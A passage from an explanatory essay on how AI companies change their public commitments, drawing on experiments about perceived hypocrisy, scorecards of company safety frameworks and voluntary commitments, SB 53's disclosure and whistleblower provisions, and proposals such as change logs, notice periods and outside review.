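Neuroscience News' *Mind Changing Can Be Risky* summarizes 15 experiments in which psychologists Kreps, Laurin and Merritt studied that penalty with 5,552 Americans. Participants read about a political or business leader who took a position for either a moral or a practical reason, then learned that the leader had changed it. *Political and business leaders who change their moral stance* (Fradera, 2018) describes one experiment with nearly 800 people. A member of Congress defended a position on the death penalty or same-sex marriage, either as "a matter of justice" or because the alternative would cost the government money. Participants rated the politician before and after the change.

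Leaders who had started from a moral position generally did worse. Fritz gives the counts for the three main ratings.

| Rating after the change | Experiments that measured it | Results in the expected direction | Statistically significant results |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hypocritical | 15 | 15 | 11 |
| Less effective | 15 | 14 | 5 |
| Less worthy of support | 5 | 4 | 3 |

The evidence is therefore strongest for hypocrisy. Fradera calls the effect modest, but even people who agreed with the new position saw the leader as more hypocritical. The effect also persisted when the leader cited the same moral value for both positions or didn't need popular support.

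The researchers found some evidence that leaders looked more courageous, though no less hypocritical, if they described an experience that had transformed them or blamed outside circumstances instead of admitting to a change of opinion. The American Psychological Association's press release goes further than the paper's abstract, claiming that such leaders also weren't seen as less effective or less worthy of support.

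If these results apply to AI companies, a chief executive may do better by blaming her competitors than by saying she was wrong. That would be a bad incentive, since blaming competitors is no more honest than admitting error when her own opinion has changed. Companies that present their policies as moral commitments should also expect a harsher reaction than those that present them as business decisions, even when both have good reasons to reverse them.

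But the participants judged fictional leaders from a few lines of text. Fritz points out that they didn't know what the leader stood to gain or how often the leader had changed position before, which people normally use to decide whether someone is sincere. Someone who has followed OpenAI for years knows much more. So the experiments don't show whether people can recognize an honest change of mind when they have good evidence.

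Fritz also warns that leaders who fear being called hypocrites may keep defending their old positions in public while acting on new ones in private. The public would then see fewer reversals and know less about what its leaders believe.

### Arrangements that don't require reading minds

Outsiders don't need to know what a leader believed if the company leaves a good enough record of what it did and why. The simplest record is a public change log. For Tarn's decision to stop publishing, the log would show the old and new wording, the date, who decided, what evidence they had, how much money was at stake and the best objection anyone raised. With a log, people could have learned from OpenAI rather than a reporter that it had removed its ban on military use.

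Stelling and colleagues found this kind of record lacking in the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies. They scored each framework on 65 criteria, mostly drawn from established practice in industries like aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that matched its best peer on every criterion would have scored 54 percent. Some companies had also weakened their commitments over time without a clear justification.

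The scores measure what companies wrote down, so a careful company with a vague document would score badly. But it is also harder to hold a company to a vague document. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. A company that has promised only to consider pausing can decide against it without breaking that promise or having a change to log.

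SB 53 now requires part of such a record. A large developer that makes a material change to its safety framework must publish the change and a justification within 30 days (Mayer Brown, 2025). This would have exposed an unannounced revision like OpenAI's if the law had covered military policies. But a company can explain the change after making it, and it can satisfy the requirement with a justification that had little to do with the decision.

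Conditions stated in advance make that harder. If Tarn had said in 2023 that it would stop publishing once attackers used a tenth of its reports, outsiders could compare its decision with its own rule. Some conditions are too sensitive to publish, because competitors or attackers could exploit them. A company could give these to an outside reviewer on a fixed date, and the reviewer could later say whether they had been met.

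A notice period protects people who relied on the old policy. With six months' warning, the hospital could find another supplier or build its own tests, and employees who had joined Tarn because of its openness could look for other jobs. OpenAI gave ChatGPT's users 24 days between announcing ads and showing the first ones. Notice periods should apply only when a company weakens a promise, since nobody benefits from a delay in adding a safeguard. A company might need an exception for emergencies, and a reviewer could check afterwards whether the emergency was real.

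A company can also leave a written promise unchanged but ignore it, and a change log would not show that. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight promises they made to the Biden administration in 2023 and 2024. It used 30 yes-or-no questions and gave a company credit only if the company's own public documents showed that it had done what it promised. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent.

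A company could have kept its promises and still scored low, because most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish evidence. A company might also have good reasons to keep its security measures secret, which could partly explain the lowest average score, 17 percent for protecting model weights, on which 11 companies scored zero. Apple had signed only five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence. The study is better evidence that the public couldn't check the promises than that companies ignored them. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what counts as keeping them, and suggest that companies report after six months on what they have done.

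Outside reviewers can check evidence that a company can't publish. They can judge whether the logs support Tarn's decision without knowing what its chief executive felt when she read them. Outside review also addresses Clifford's worry about investigators who already believe the answer, as long as the company doesn't choose reviewers who share its view or depend on its money. Stelling and colleagues found little independent oversight even inside the 12 companies they assessed, seven of which scored zero on internal audit.

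Employees can also help hold leaders to account, because they sometimes know when an official explanation is false. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, employees can now report a large developer to the authorities if they believe it isn't following its safety framework or has made materially false statements about it.

### Whether penalties teach companies to promise nothing

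If critics attack every company that changes a commitment, companies are safest making no commitments. Cohere's framework contained few of the commitments that Stelling and colleagues looked for, so critics had little they could accuse the company of abandoning. Kreps and colleagues come close to recommending silence when they advise leaders to avoid moral talk unless they have "true, enduring conviction".

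Omnicare made a similar argument to the Supreme Court, warning that companies would stop sharing opinions with investors if they could be liable for sincere ones. The Court wasn't persuaded, because wanting to sell things gives companies a reason to keep talking, and they can avoid liability by disclosing the basis for an opinion or how tentative it is. AI companies have similar reasons to make promises, which attract employees and customers. But discussing catastrophic risk is unlikely to help sales, so they have less reason to do it. A commenter on *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* argues that the ban on false statements is still worthwhile if the law also forces companies to discuss the risk in enough detail.

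A better reply is that people can penalize a company for how it changes a promise rather than for changing it. Suppose a promise would bring Tarn $10 million in extra business, and there is a 30 percent chance that Tarn will later have to drop it. If dropping it always costs $50 million in lost trust, the expected cost is $15 million, so Tarn should not make the promise. If dropping it with notice, evidence and outside review costs only $5 million, the expected cost falls to $1.5 million, and the promise is worth making. Tarn would also save $45 million by following that process if it did have to drop the promise.

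This works only if critics treat a well-explained change more leniently, and the experiments by Kreps and colleagues suggest that the public may not. Boards, regulators and large customers have more time and more reason to read the explanation carefully. They could write the distinction into contracts and rules, for example by letting a customer leave without penalty when a supplier weakens a promise without notice.

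Some promises would still disappear, including some that companies would have kept. The loss would be greatest for promises about distant dangers, where a company can't yet say what evidence would change its mind. But it could commit to a procedure, such as giving 90 days' notice and showing its evidence to an outside reviewer before weakening a safeguard.
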